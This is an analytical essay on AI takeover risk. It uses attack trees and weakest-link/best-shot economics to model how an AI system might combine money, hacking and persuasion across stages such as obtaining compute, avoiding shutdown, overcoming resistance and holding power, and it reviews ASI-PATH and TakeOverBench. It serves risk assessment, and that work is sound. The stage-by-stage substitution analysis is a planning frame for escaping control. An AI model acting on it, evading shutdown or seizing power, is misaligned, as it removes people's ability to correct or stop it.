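# Weakest-link and best-shot structure in AI takeover plans that combine money, hacking and persuasion

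## The ideas needed: attack trees, weakest links and best shots

AI takeover means AI systems gaining decisive power over human affairs that people did not grant and cannot take back. Assessing the risk means asking which abilities a system would need to take over, and in what combination. For example, how far could a system get if it were excellent at hacking but poor at earning money and persuading people?

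Money, hacking and persuasion are three routes to power for an AI system. It uses money when, for example, it sells services online and rents computers with the proceeds. Hacking means taking unauthorised control of computers, such as a company's servers. Persuasion means getting people to act as the system wants, for instance by talking an employee into approving a request they would normally refuse.

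How far the lopsided system gets depends on the structure of its plan. If any one route will do, its hacking is enough and its weaknesses elsewhere don't matter. When a stage of the plan needs all three routes at once, the system's worst ability sets the limit, and getting better at hacking does not help. Economists call the first case best-shot and the second weakest-link, and computer-security analysts use a diagram called an attack tree for plans that mix them. Neither group developed these tools with AI takeover in mind, so applying them to it is an inference, though most of the steps are simple logic.

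### How contributions combine

A public good is something that a whole group enjoys once it exists, such as protection from floods. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of the members' contributions: X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, gives cuts in greenhouse gases as an example. Each country's cut adds to the total, but none is enough if the other countries keep polluting.

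In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules. He illustrated one with a low-lying island called Anarchia, an example Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods everybody, so nine dikes of three metres and one of one metre give the whole island one metre of protection. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) writes this weakest-link rule as X = min(x_i), where x_i is person i's contribution and X is what the community gets. The same rule applies to a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and to a line of people passing bricks by hand.

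Under the best-shot rule, X = max(x_i), only the highest contribution counts. Econ Focus gives the example of asteroid defence, where one successful interception protects everyone on Earth. Missile defence against a single warhead works the same way, because one hit is enough however many other interceptors miss.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, brought the three rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city wall. If the city's safety depends on the wall's overall strength, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers can come over at the lowest point, safety depends on the minimum effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the maximum. Varian adds that many systems mix these rules. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, treat the minimum and maximum as the two limits of one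 general formula that also covers the cases in between.

Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's idea to alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and found that different rules can lead to very different policy conclusions. It is also easy to choose the wrong rule, because a technology can look best-shot without making the group around it work that way. Dutheil de la Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy (2014), in *SDI, NATO, and the Social Composition Function*, studied the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, which looks like a best-shot good for the whole of NATO. Using data for 1970 to 1990, they found no shift in the alliance from the sum rule towards best-shot, and concluded that the programme was a public good for the United States but not for NATO.

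Even the island is not a clear-cut case. Brooks objects that a nervous islander could build a dike around all of their own land, including the inland border. He takes a square island divided equally between two owners, A and B. A's sea front is as long as two sides of the square and the inland wall is as long as one, so protection costs A 50% more per unit of height, but A no longer depends on B. In symbols (which are not Brooks's own), if a and b are the heights of the two sea dikes and w is the height of the inland wall, A's protection is min(a, max(b, w)). A still needs a good sea dike, but on the inland side either B's dike or A's own wall is enough.

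A stage is weakest-link only as long as there is no way around the weak contribution, which is probably the most useful point in the economics for takeover plans. An analyst who says that an AI system "needs" persuasion at some stage is also claiming that no substitute for persuasion exists there, or that the system lacks the resources to use one.

### Schneier's safe

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, down to basic steps that the analyst does not divide further. Gates join the parts. An OR gate succeeds if at least one of its parts does, and an AND gate succeeds only if all of them do. Schneier (1999) explained the method in *Attack Trees* using the example of a burglar who wants to open a safe.

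The goal, an open safe, sits at the top. An OR gate below it gives four choices: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly in the first place so that it opens easily later. Learning the combination is a subgoal with its own alternatives, finding it written down or getting it from the owner. Ways of getting it from the owner include bribery and eavesdropping. Eavesdropping has an AND gate below it, because the burglar has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

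The analyst then labels every basic step "possible" or "impossible" and works upwards. An OR gate is possible if any of its parts is possible, and an AND gate only if all of them are. In Schneier's example, which he warns is purely illustrative, the two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Because bribery is possible, so is getting the combination from the owner, and therefore learning the combination and opening the safe, since each of these goals is an OR gate. Eavesdropping is an AND gate with two parts, and it is not among the possible attacks, so at least one of its parts must be impossible.

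The labels depend on the attacker. Schneier stresses that attackers differ in skill, access, money and appetite for risk, so a defender worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail, while one worried about organised crime cannot. Because the tree itself stays the same, an analyst comparing AI systems can draw a plan once, then label it for a system that hacks well and persuades badly, and again for one with the opposite strengths.

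Schneier's other example is a tree for reading someone's email when they encrypt it with the program PGP. Breaking the encryption is one branch. The others include recording the victim's keystrokes and photographing the screen, and several are far easier. A defender who doubles the length of the encryption key therefore strengthens the branch that an attacker was least likely to use. An attacker who is hopeless at codebreaking also loses very little, because under an OR gate a weakness matters only if the attacker is weak at everything else too.

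### Gates as minimum and maximum

Attack trees fit closely with Hirshleifer's rules. If 1 means possible and 0 means impossible, an AND gate takes the lowest value among its parts, which is the weakest-link rule, and an OR gate takes the highest, which is the best-shot rule.

The match also holds for degrees of ability. Suppose an analyst scores a system's money, cyber and persuasion abilities on one scale, and a stage requires a score of at least t on each route used. If the stage needs all three routes (AND), it succeeds when the lowest score is at least t, so the hardest version of the stage that the system can manage is min(money, cyber, persuasion). If any one route is enough (OR), it succeeds when the highest score is at least t, so the hardest version is max(money, cyber, persuasion).

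This argument works only if the three scores are comparable, so that a 7 in hacking means the same, relative to what the stage demands, as a 7 in persuasion. Nobody has such a scale ready-made, and any numbers put on it are rough judgements. The rule also covers only abilities, since costs and probabilities pass up a tree in other ways. The oldest of the three rules, the plain sum, has no gate in Schneier's basic tree. If an AI system needs a certain amount of money and can raise part of it by working and part by theft, neither AND nor OR fits well, because the two amounts add together and neither is enough alone. An analyst has to treat the total as a single step.

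An OR gate for an attacker is an AND gate for the defender. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) studies contests in which the attacker wins by breaking one target, while the defender has to hold all of them. Similarly, if any one of the three routes would give an AI system computing power, the people trying to prevent that must close all three.

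Defending several targets at once can take a much larger budget than attacking them. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a formula for the defender's prospects in contests of this kind, when both sides spread fixed budgets over several targets. With equal budgets and one target, the defender's equilibrium payoff is 1/2, on a scale where the two sides' payoffs add up to 1. With three targets it falls to 1/6, and the defender needs three times the attacker's budget to get back to 1/2. But the model assumes that every target is equally exposed. An AI system that is good only at hacking does not threaten all three routes equally, so a defender who knows the system's profile probably needs less than three times its budget.

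People seem to grasp the attacker's side of this structure readily and may over-apply it. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play attackers and defenders over four targets. In one version of the game, spending more on a target improved the odds of winning it but didn't guarantee a win, and in theory attackers should have spread their spending over all four. They did so less than a quarter of the time, and more than half the time they attacked one target at most. The researchers suggest that subjects naturally concentrate their resources when a single success is enough.

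### Where the analogy stops

Hirshleifer's contributors are separate people, each with their own reasons for building or not building. In Varian's version, person i receives P(F)·v_i − c_i·x_i, where F is the combined effort under whichever rule applies, P(F) is the chance that the system works, v_i is what success is worth to that person, x_i is their effort, and c_i is the cost to them of each unit of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour, so the person who values success least relative to their costs sets the level for everyone. Much of the economic literature is about such incentives. In the experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed that people leave the work to others least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot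 rule.

In a takeover plan, a single actor usually controls the money, hacking and persuasion, so there are no separate contributors who might leave the work to one another. The weakest-link and best-shot formulas still apply, but the predictions about who will contribute do not, at least until several AI systems share a plan.

A single actor has some advantages over the islanders. An islander with a high dike cannot order a neighbour to build, but an AI system limited by weak persuasion can move effort there from hacking. It can also use one route to make up for another, by hacking to steal money or by paying people it could not persuade. A low score on one route therefore limits the system less than a low dike limits the island's protection, unless the system has little time to make up the difference or lacks the skill to turn one route into another.

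### One plan with both structures

An invented example is a plan with two stages, both of which must succeed. In the first, the system obtains computing power by renting computers, breaking into them, or persuading someone to give it access. Any one of these routes is enough. In the second, it must keep a large industrial site running for years without the owners' consent. In this example, that requires all three of money for suppliers, cyber access to control the machines, and persuasion to keep the staff at work. The tree has an AND gate at the top, with an OR gate under it for the computing stage and another AND gate for the site.

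The skilled hacker from the opening question might score 9 for cyber access, 2 for money and 3 for persuasion. If the computing stage requires level 6 and the site requires level 4, the system passes the computing stage because its best score is 9, but fails at the site because its worst is 2. Raising its cyber access score to 10 would not change either result. Raising only its money score to 5 would not get it past the site either, because its lowest score would then be 3, for persuasion.

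A workaround changes the result, as it did on the island. If the system could pay the staff enough that they needed no persuading, the site would require cyber access, money, and either money or persuasion. The formula is min(cyber, money, max(money, persuasion)), which reduces to min(cyber, money). Persuasion no longer affects the result and money becomes the only obstacle, though higher wages might well raise the amount of money the stage requires.

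A second system scores 5 on every route. It could run the site but never gets that far, because its best score is below the 6 required at the computing stage. If that stage required only 5, this all-rounder would complete the whole plan, while the hacker would still fail at the site. If the computing stage still required 6 but the site required only 2, only the hacker would succeed.

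## Defining the takeover goal and dividing the plan into stages

In that example, the plan's two stages were given, but anyone assessing a real AI system has to choose the stages first. If they choose poorly, they will get a wrong answer even if every gate below the stages is right.

An analyst can safely start by fixing the goal at the top of the tree, then list the functions that any plan must perform to reach it, put those functions in order, and only then attach the routes. A function is a result, such as having enough computing power, while breaking into a data centre is one method of achieving it. An analyst who enters the break-in as a stage rules out renting computers or persuading someone to lend them.

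### Choosing the top event

Engineers who study accidents use fault trees, which are closely related to attack trees and have the same AND and OR gates. They call the outcome at the top of the tree, such as a reactor meltdown, the top event. Takeover, meaning lasting control of the world, is only one of at least three top events that an assessment of dangerous AI could use. The others are an AI running outside its developer's control and a catastrophe.

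An AI that only has to run outside its developer's control needs computers and a way to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't have to defeat anyone. Causing a catastrophe may take far more force, but the AI doesn't have to be in charge afterwards, or even still be running. Lasting control requires the AI to hold power for years against people who want it back.

The top event also determines what counts as success. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) puts catastrophe at the top of a fault tree called ASI-PATH. For that event to occur, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is an AI that far exceeds people in every kind of intelligence, must gain an advantage large enough for complete world domination and use it to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not catastrophic in itself,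 and accept that others may contest this. A superintelligence that took over and then ruled harmlessly would therefore not trigger ASI-PATH's top event. An analyst interested in takeover mainly needs the half of the tree about gaining the advantage, but in much more detail.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws separate pathways for sudden and gradual loss of control. In the sudden case, a single superintelligent AI builds weapons and humanity dies out. Chin bases this pathway on a work of fiction and notes that arguments for such scenarios typically leave out the physical steps. In the gradual case, AI systems displace human workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. No system has to intend that outcome, and people hand over much of the power themselves. An attack tree suits the sudden case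 far better, because the gradual case has no attacker whose abilities an analyst could score. Chin concedes that for each risk, other scenarios may be just as plausible as the one shown.

### The five stages

The field has no standard list of takeover stages. *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a project to review existing models of existential risk from AI, on the premise that no consolidated overview of them exists. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds a similar gap. Cybersecurity analysts share a catalogue of attackers' steps, MITRE ATT&CK, but there is no equivalent for loss of control.

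The five stages below are therefore an inference from what takeover means. Lasting control requires all of them. The two right-hand columns, also inferences, show which stages the less demanding top events require.

| Stage | What the system must achieve | Needed to run outside its developer's control? | Needed for a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining money and computing power | Somewhere to run, and funds for whatever it cannot get free | Yes | Usually |
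| Staying in operation | Avoiding discovery and shutdown, or surviving them | Yes | Until the harm is under way |
| Gaining people's cooperation and physical means | People, machines or sites that act for it in the physical world | Little or none | Depends on the kind of harm |
| Overcoming resistance | Defeating, deterring or disabling governments and others who try to stop it | No | Only as far as they could prevent the harm |
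| Holding power | Keeping itself supplied and preventing people from taking control back | No | No |

Two of the names could mislead. Money is a route when the system pays for something, but obtaining money is part of a stage, and the system might do it by working, hacking or persuasion. Gaining people's cooperation doesn't have to rely on persuasion, because the system could also hire people or take control of machines that do the same work.

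One stage comes before another if the second uses what the first produces. Staying in operation has no end point, so it continues through every later stage. Obtaining resources is a loop, because money buys computing power that can earn more money. A tree can't show a loop, so the analyst has to break it by asking how much money and computing power the system needs when the next stage begins.

An AND gate joins the five stages, so the plan needs all of them, but some may be complete before it starts. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* describes AI systems that people have already deployed in different roles. Such systems start with computing power, and perhaps with authority over staff and equipment. The analyst should mark these stages as complete but leave them in the tree, because the people who granted the resources might withdraw them.

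### Why the routes come last

Splitting takeover at the top of the tree into takeover by money, by hacking and by persuasion leaves out plans that change route from one stage to the next, because each route then has to carry the system through all five stages alone. If each route could complete any stage, there would be 3^5 = 243 ways of choosing one route per stage, and a tree split by route would contain only three of them.

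Splitting the tree by route instead of by function can also lower its score. Let a(r, s) be how well a system can perform stage s by route r, on a scale comparable across stages. A tree split by route scores each route by its worst stage and takes the highest of those scores, which gives max over r of min over s of a(r, s). A tree split by function scores each stage by its best route and takes the lowest of those scores, which gives min over s of max over r of a(r, s). The second result is never lower than the first, because the best route for each stage is at least as good there as any single route used throughout.

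Suppose a system scores 8 at obtaining computing power by hacking and 3 at obtaining it by persuasion. It scores 2 at gaining people's cooperation by hacking and 7 at gaining it by persuasion. Splitting the tree by route gives max(min(8, 2), min(3, 7)) = 3, while splitting it by function gives min(max(8, 3), max(2, 7)) = 7. The split by route greatly understates the danger, because the system can obtain computing power by hacking and then persuade people to help.

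Splitting by route can also make a plan look too easy. If holding power takes money, cyber access and persuasion together, an analyst may leave money and persuasion out of a branch called "takeover by hacking" because they don't naturally fit there.

### ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum's 2016 tree was an early attempt to apply fault trees to the subject. It reflects the debates of its time, which centred on a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it becomes superintelligent. Catastrophe in ASI-PATH requires six conditions, all joined by AND:

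- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people build a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- people's attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

The structure comes from the published literature. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in their model, because many of the values were highly uncertain, and they expected the model to change. Most of its detail concerns how a seed AI could arise and how safety measures could fail. The model treats everything after containment fails, from obtaining money to overcoming resistance, as a single step in which the superintelligence gains its decisive advantage. Kaj Sotala's later disjunctive scenarios break that step down further.

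Two of Barrett and Baum's devices are still useful. They added catch-all branches, such as "other seed AI", for possibilities not yet described, and they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?" where they did not know the structure. For example, if safety measures built in before self-improvement are enough to make an AI's goals safe, failure requires both those measures and the later ones to fail (AND). If the AI needs both kinds of measure, the failure of either is enough (OR). Barrett and Baum suggest working through every combination of gates, perhaps assigning a probability to each.

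Their account of containment shows how easy it is to choose the wrong gate. They divide containment into limits on self-improvement and barriers around the finished superintelligence. They say containment fails if either of these fails, which is an OR gate. But in the next sentence they say the superintelligence gains its advantage if the AI takes off and nothing then contains it, which is an AND gate. AND fits their definition of containment better, because effective barriers would hold even an AI that had improved itself freely.

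### TakeOverBench

PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, two organisations that campaign on AI risk, run the website TakeOverBench. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026) introduced it in January 2026 as a benchmark for AI takeover. The site tracks progress on dangerous capabilities and links those capabilities to takeover scenarios.

The capabilities come from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, who listed nine that developers should test for:

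- cyber-offence;
- deception;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- political strategy;
- weapons acquisition;
- long-horizon planning;
- AI development;
- situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of what it is and whether people are testing it;
- self-proliferation, which includes escaping, earning money and running other AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues do not present this list as a plan or as complete. They expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, and they leave finding the most dangerous combinations to further research. They also point out that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks.

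Some entries, such as cyber-offence, are close to being routes, while self-proliferation is a small tree. In Shevlane and colleagues' examples, a model might escape by exploiting a software vulnerability or winning over an engineer, and might earn money from online piecework or ransomware. Each pair is an OR gate. The model must also turn the money into computing power.

TakeOverBench describes four takeover scenarios and lists the capabilities each requires. Takeover with weapons of mass destruction requires seven capabilities, and takeover by persuasion requires six. Both lists include cyber-offence, self-proliferation, long-horizon planning and situational awareness. Collusion requires three capabilities (long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy), and self-improvement requires only AI development.

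The persuasion list is a good argument for dividing a plan by function, since even a scenario named after one route also requires hacking. The self-improvement list looks much less demanding because it covers only the start of the process. In TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving*, repeated improvement leads to capabilities for autonomy, resource acquisition and influence, which the system must still use to get through the other stages. An analyst could treat AI development as a shared step, meaning a step or ability that feeds more than one part of the tree. The collusion list is short because, in that scenario, people have already put the AI systems in powerful positions.

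The team supports each scenario with a narrative and a few sources. For self-improvement, these include classic arguments by I. J. Good, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and later work on evaluating AI models and automating research. For persuasion, they include a paper on AI and manipulation and a report by the AI company Anthropic on a cyber-espionage campaign. Such sources can make a scenario plausible without showing whether every capability on its list is necessary.

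TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that its scenario requires the listed capabilities and that takeovers like it become possible once AI systems have them. The list is therefore wrong if a system could do without one of the capabilities or would need something else as well. The team concedes that each narrative is one of many possible ones and that experts may disagree about how likely the scenarios are.

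The team also warns that benchmark scores may not reflect the underlying capability. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* uses a forecasting test to represent political strategy and, for persuasion, a game in which a model tries to make its conversation partner say a particular word. A high score on either is weak evidence that a system could complete a stage of a takeover plan.

### Missing alternatives and missing requirements

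Trees and lists like these can make takeover look harder than it is if they omit alternatives, and easier if they omit requirements. An OR gate takes the maximum of its branches, so adding a missing alternative can raise its value but never lower it. Adding a missing requirement to an AND gate, which takes the minimum, can lower its value but never raise it.

Jackson and colleagues are mainly worried about missing alternatives. Risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so the workshop suggested that many current methods give a lower bound on the risk. But the result is a lower bound only if the model includes every requirement of the scenarios it covers. A tree that omits some alternatives and some requirements could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

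A reviewer can look for missing alternatives by taking each step shown as indispensable in the tree, assuming it is blocked, and looking for another way to reach the same result. Steps that specify a method deserve the most suspicion. Some alternatives require no skill from the AI, since a person might give it what it needs.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a more systematic way to search for missing OR branches. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance and severity of accidents in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. The adapted version sorts the features of an AI system and its surroundings, called aspects, into four groups: capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (such as tools and access) and the areas of life that could be harmed. In "bottleneck analysis", the assessor raises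 one aspect to its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. The name is slightly confusing, since a bottleneck is usually whatever is in shortest supply. In a takeover tree, an analyst could raise cyber ability alone and add any new way through a stage as an OR branch.

To find missing requirements, the reviewer assumes that every listed step has succeeded and works forwards until either the stage's result follows or something else turns out to be necessary. A long jump, such as the one in ASI-PATH from failed containment to world-dominating advantage, may mean that requirements are missing.

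Wisakanto and colleagues also have assessors look for results that depend on a combination of aspects. In their example, logical reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a system together allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would allow. Assessors check aspects in pairs, but rely on lists of known and imagined threats for larger combinations, which are too numerous to check individually. A takeover tree with three routes is easier to check, since each stage has only three pairs and one combination of all three.

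No search will find every branch. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can create new paths to failure that are not in any standard diagram. A catch-all "other" branch shows that the tree may be incomplete, but it is hard to label. Marking it possible makes the OR gate above it possible regardless of the other branches, while marking it impossible has the same effect as leaving it out. It is probably best to evaluate the tree both with the branch marked possible and with it marked impossible.

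More detail doesn't always improve a model. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data could justify very complex models, which may give a false sense of accuracy. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth for their framework, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". The workshop participants also leaned towards using several models with different assumptions. Two trees that give different estimates of the risk can still guide a decision if the same defence reduces it most in both.

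The five stages need the same checks. Overcoming resistance is perhaps the least clearly necessary, because a system that people trusted or didn't notice might meet very little resistance. The stages also leave out whether an AI system would try to take over at all, which ASI-PATH partly covers through its conditions on goals. If every stage is possible, a system that tried the plan could carry it out, but the tree gives no probability that it would try.

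## Testing whether a stage needs every route or only one

Once the stages are settled, the analyst has to decide whether each one needs money, cyber access and persuasion together (an AND gate) or only one of them (an OR gate). First impressions are unreliable, because a stage can seem to need only hacking when it also needs a cooperative bank, or seem to need all three routes when enough money could substitute for the other two.

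An analyst can get further by asking four questions about each stage:

1. If the system lost one route entirely, could it finish the job with the others?
2. If it became twice as good at one route, would the result improve?
3. Does the stage need a minimum of each route, below which nothing works?
4. Must the steps come in a fixed order?

These questions are an inference from the logic of attack trees and the economics of public goods, not an established procedure.

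### Removing and doubling a route

Suppose a system keeps its money and its ability to hack but cannot persuade anyone. If it could still finish the stage, persuasion is not necessary there. Repeating this test for each route shows which ones are necessary, but not whether any single route is enough, because a stage that needs any two of the three can also be finished with one missing. The analyst also has to remove the routes in pairs and check whether the remaining one is enough.

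With three routes, finding the smallest combinations that work means checking only seven: each route alone, each pair, and all three together. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines a minimal attack as a set of steps that reaches the goal when no smaller part of it does. In the paper's example, a thief can get a PIN code by stealing a notebook, or by intercepting transactions and also breaking weak encryption. Doing all three would also work, but it is not a minimal attack because some of the steps are unnecessary.

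In basic attack trees, adding a step never makes a successful attack fail, so the list of minimal attacks describes the whole tree. Takeover plans don't fit this assumption perfectly, because a clumsy attempt at persuasion could alert people to a break-in that would otherwise have worked.

Three routes allow 18 different gates, counted by their possible lists of minimal attacks. Only two of these are an AND of all three routes and an OR of all three. Half of the 18 leave out at least one route, and others are mixtures, such as cyber access together with either money or persuasion. If an analyst asks only whether a stage is weakest-link or best-shot, both answers will therefore often be wrong.

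Removing a route shows whether the stage needs it, but not how much a higher or lower level on it matters. To find that out, the analyst imagines doubling the system's level on each route in turn. Under an AND gate, doubling the weakest route helps and doubling the strongest does nothing. Under an OR gate, the reverse is true. If both help, the stage is somewhere between an AND gate and an OR gate.

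Doubling a route may make no difference for either of two reasons. If the stage needs every route (an AND gate), the system may already have plenty of that one. If the stage needs only one route (an OR gate), the doubled route may be a poor alternative that the system doesn't need. Removing the route distinguishes these cases, because the stage then fails under the AND gate but still succeeds under the OR gate.

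### A scale from the lowest level to the highest

Economists call the general formula that Cornes and Hartley use, with the minimum and maximum as its limits, the constant-elasticity formula, because the ease with which one contribution replaces another depends on a single fixed number, r:

X = (Σ a_i x_i^r)^(1/r)

Here x_i is the system's level on route i, a_i is the weight of that route, and X is the result. If the weights add up to 1, a system with the same level on every route gets that level as its result, whatever r is.

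The parameter r describes how well strength on one route makes up for weakness on another. When r is very low, strength on the other routes hardly makes up for a weak one. At r = 1, each route makes up for the others at a constant rate. When r is very high, the result depends almost entirely on the strongest route.

The value of r determines how much the highest and lowest levels affect the result. Suppose a system has levels of 9 for cyber access, 4 for money and 1 for persuasion, and each route has a weight of one third. If r is 10, the formula raises each level to the tenth power. The 9 becomes about 3.5 billion and the 4 about 1 million, so the highest level accounts for nearly all of the sum. If r is −1, the formula uses the reciprocals 1/9, 1/4 and 1, so the lowest level supplies the largest term. The formula is undefined at r = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as r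 approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted routes is the cube root of the product of their levels.

| Rule | Value of r | Levels 9, 4 and 1 | Strongest route doubled | Weakest route doubled | Weakest route removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest-link) | Towards minus infinity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | Towards 0 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
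| Average | 1 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Maximum (best-shot) | Towards plus infinity | 9 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

The geometric mean row shows most clearly that a stage can need all three routes without being weakest-link. Removing persuasion reduces the result to zero, so every route is necessary, yet doubling cyber access still raises the result from 3.3 to 4.2. The same is true to a lesser degree at r = −1, where doubling cyber access raises the result from 2.2 to 2.3. An analyst who finds that a stage needs every route therefore knows only that r is zero or less, and has to use the doubling question to find out whether the worst route sets the limit.

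Doubling also favors the strongest route, since it adds 9 points to cyber access and only 1 to persuasion. If the system can add just one point, the geometric mean rises to 4.2 if the point goes to persuasion and to 3.4 if it goes to cyber access. Cornes and Hartley call a case "weaker-link" when an extra unit from a low contributor adds more than one from a high contributor, which happens when r is below 1. In "better-shot" cases, where r is above 1, an extra unit adds more where the level is already high.

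Nobody has measured r for any stage of a takeover plan, so a value as exact as −0.7 would be unfounded. The formula can still narrow the range. If a system could do nothing without persuasion, r can't be positive. If better hacking would still help a system that persuades badly, the stage isn't at the weakest-link extreme.

A single value of r also applies to every pair of routes, so it doesn't suit a stage that needs cyber access and either money or persuasion. Money and persuasion can substitute for each other there, but neither can substitute for cyber access. A combined rule such as min(cyber, max(money, persuasion)) fits better, and it gives 4 for the system in the table.

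### Gates between AND and OR

A k-of-n gate succeeds if at least k of its n parts succeed. An OR gate is 1-of-n and an AND gate is n-of-n, so with three routes the only other case is 2-of-3. Suppose a company releases a valuable file to anyone who can satisfy two of three checks: a payment, a valid login and a manager's approval. An analyst can draw this as an OR gate above three AND gates, one for each pair of checks.

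When the routes have levels instead of yes-or-no labels, a k-of-n gate takes the kth-highest level. For levels of 9, 4 and 1, a 2-of-3 gate gives 4. Doubling the strongest or weakest route leaves the result at 4, but doubling the middle one raises it to 8. An analyst who tested only the strongest and weakest routes would wrongly conclude that no improvement helps.

An all-rounder does better than the specialist under a 2-of-3 gate. A system with 5 on every route scores 5, while the specialist scores 4, although the specialist scores much higher under an OR gate.

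The parts of an ordinary AND gate can succeed in any order or at the same time. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also describe a sequential AND, whose parts must succeed in a fixed order. In one of their examples, a pickpocket who relies on luck must walk next to the victim, and then a traffic accident must happen. A skilled pickpocket must also walk next to the victim, but needs fast fingers instead of an accident. He always has those, so the order doesn't matter and an ordinary AND gate is enough.

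A fixed order makes the stage take longer but doesn't change which routes are necessary. If three steps take two, five and three weeks, a system that can do them all at once finishes in five weeks, while one that must do them in order needs ten. The extra five weeks give people more time to notice, and anything the system gained in the first step has to last until the final step.

The order of the steps also affects which levels the analyst should use. A system that starts with no money may have plenty by the third step if the first step was a theft. Scoring the money it had at the start would make the stage look harder than it is.

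Some stages are weakest-link at first and best-shot later. For example, a stage might need a minimum level m on every route to get started, after which the system can expand by whichever route it does best. Then X = 0 if min(x_i) is below m, and X = max(x_i) otherwise.

With cyber access at 9, money at 4, persuasion at 1 and a minimum of 2 for each, the result is 0. Doubling cyber access to 18 changes nothing, but raising persuasion from 1 to 2 lifts the result from 0 to 9. After that, raising persuasion further has no effect unless it exceeds cyber access, and doubling cyber access doubles the result. An analyst who tested the effect of doubling levels only before persuasion reached 2 would call the stage weakest-link, while one who tested it only afterwards would call it best-shot.

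It therefore helps to ask the doubling question at several levels, including some the system has not reached yet. Thresholds also make it risky to extrapolate from past performance, because a small improvement in a system's worst ability can suddenly let it use its stronger ones.

### When one route can buy another

Using one route to make up for another changes the rule for how a stage combines its routes. In *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus study cooperation between countries on weakest-link goods and remark in passing that transfers in kind basically turn the weakest-link rule into a sum. On Hirshleifer's island, a transfer in kind would mean that somebody with a high dike helped build the dike on a neighbour's stretch of coast.

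If the system can move effort freely between routes, levels of 9, 4 and 1 even out at 14/3, or about 4.7 each. The lowest level then equals the original average, so free transfers have the same effect as raising r from minus infinity to 1. This is the best case for the system, because converting one route into another usually wastes some effort. If the system could only move effort from cyber access to persuasion, and lost half of it, the lowest level would reach about 3.7.

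Money is probably the easiest route to convert into the others, since people sell so many things. Suppose a stage seems to need both access to a computer system and help from an insider (cyber AND persuasion). If money can buy both the access and the help, the stage becomes (cyber OR money) AND (persuasion OR money), which is equivalent to money OR (cyber AND persuasion). The apparent AND is then an OR, and a system with enough money can pass the stage even if it can neither hack nor persuade.

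Purchases have limits, though. Suppose money can buy the inside help but not the access, and only for tasks up to difficulty K. The system can then manage the stage up to difficulty min(cyber, max(persuasion, min(money, K))). For the system with 9 for cyber access, 4 for money and 1 for persuasion, the result is 1 if money can't buy help at all, 4 if there is no limit, and 2 if K is 2. When K is 2, either money or persuasion can supply the inside help up to difficulty 2, but harder versions of the stage need persuasion, however much money the system has.

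K may be low because sellers refuse. Some people won't take a bribe, some companies check who their customers are, and some goods are not for sale. A larger budget won't overcome a flat refusal. The analyst should ask who would have to agree to the sale and what they would need to believe about the buyer. If the buyer has to deceive them, the stage still needs persuasion.

A purchase may also complete one stage of the plan but attract attention that makes another stage, staying in operation, harder. An analyst who records only the successful purchase will make the whole plan look easier than it is, so the tree has to include the risk of discovery.

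Whether one route can replace another can depend as much on time as on price. Hiring and training staff might take a year, so if the system needs them next week, it can't use money instead of persuading the existing staff. The same stage can therefore be an AND gate with a short deadline and an OR gate with a long one, so it makes sense to write the deadline next to the gate.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

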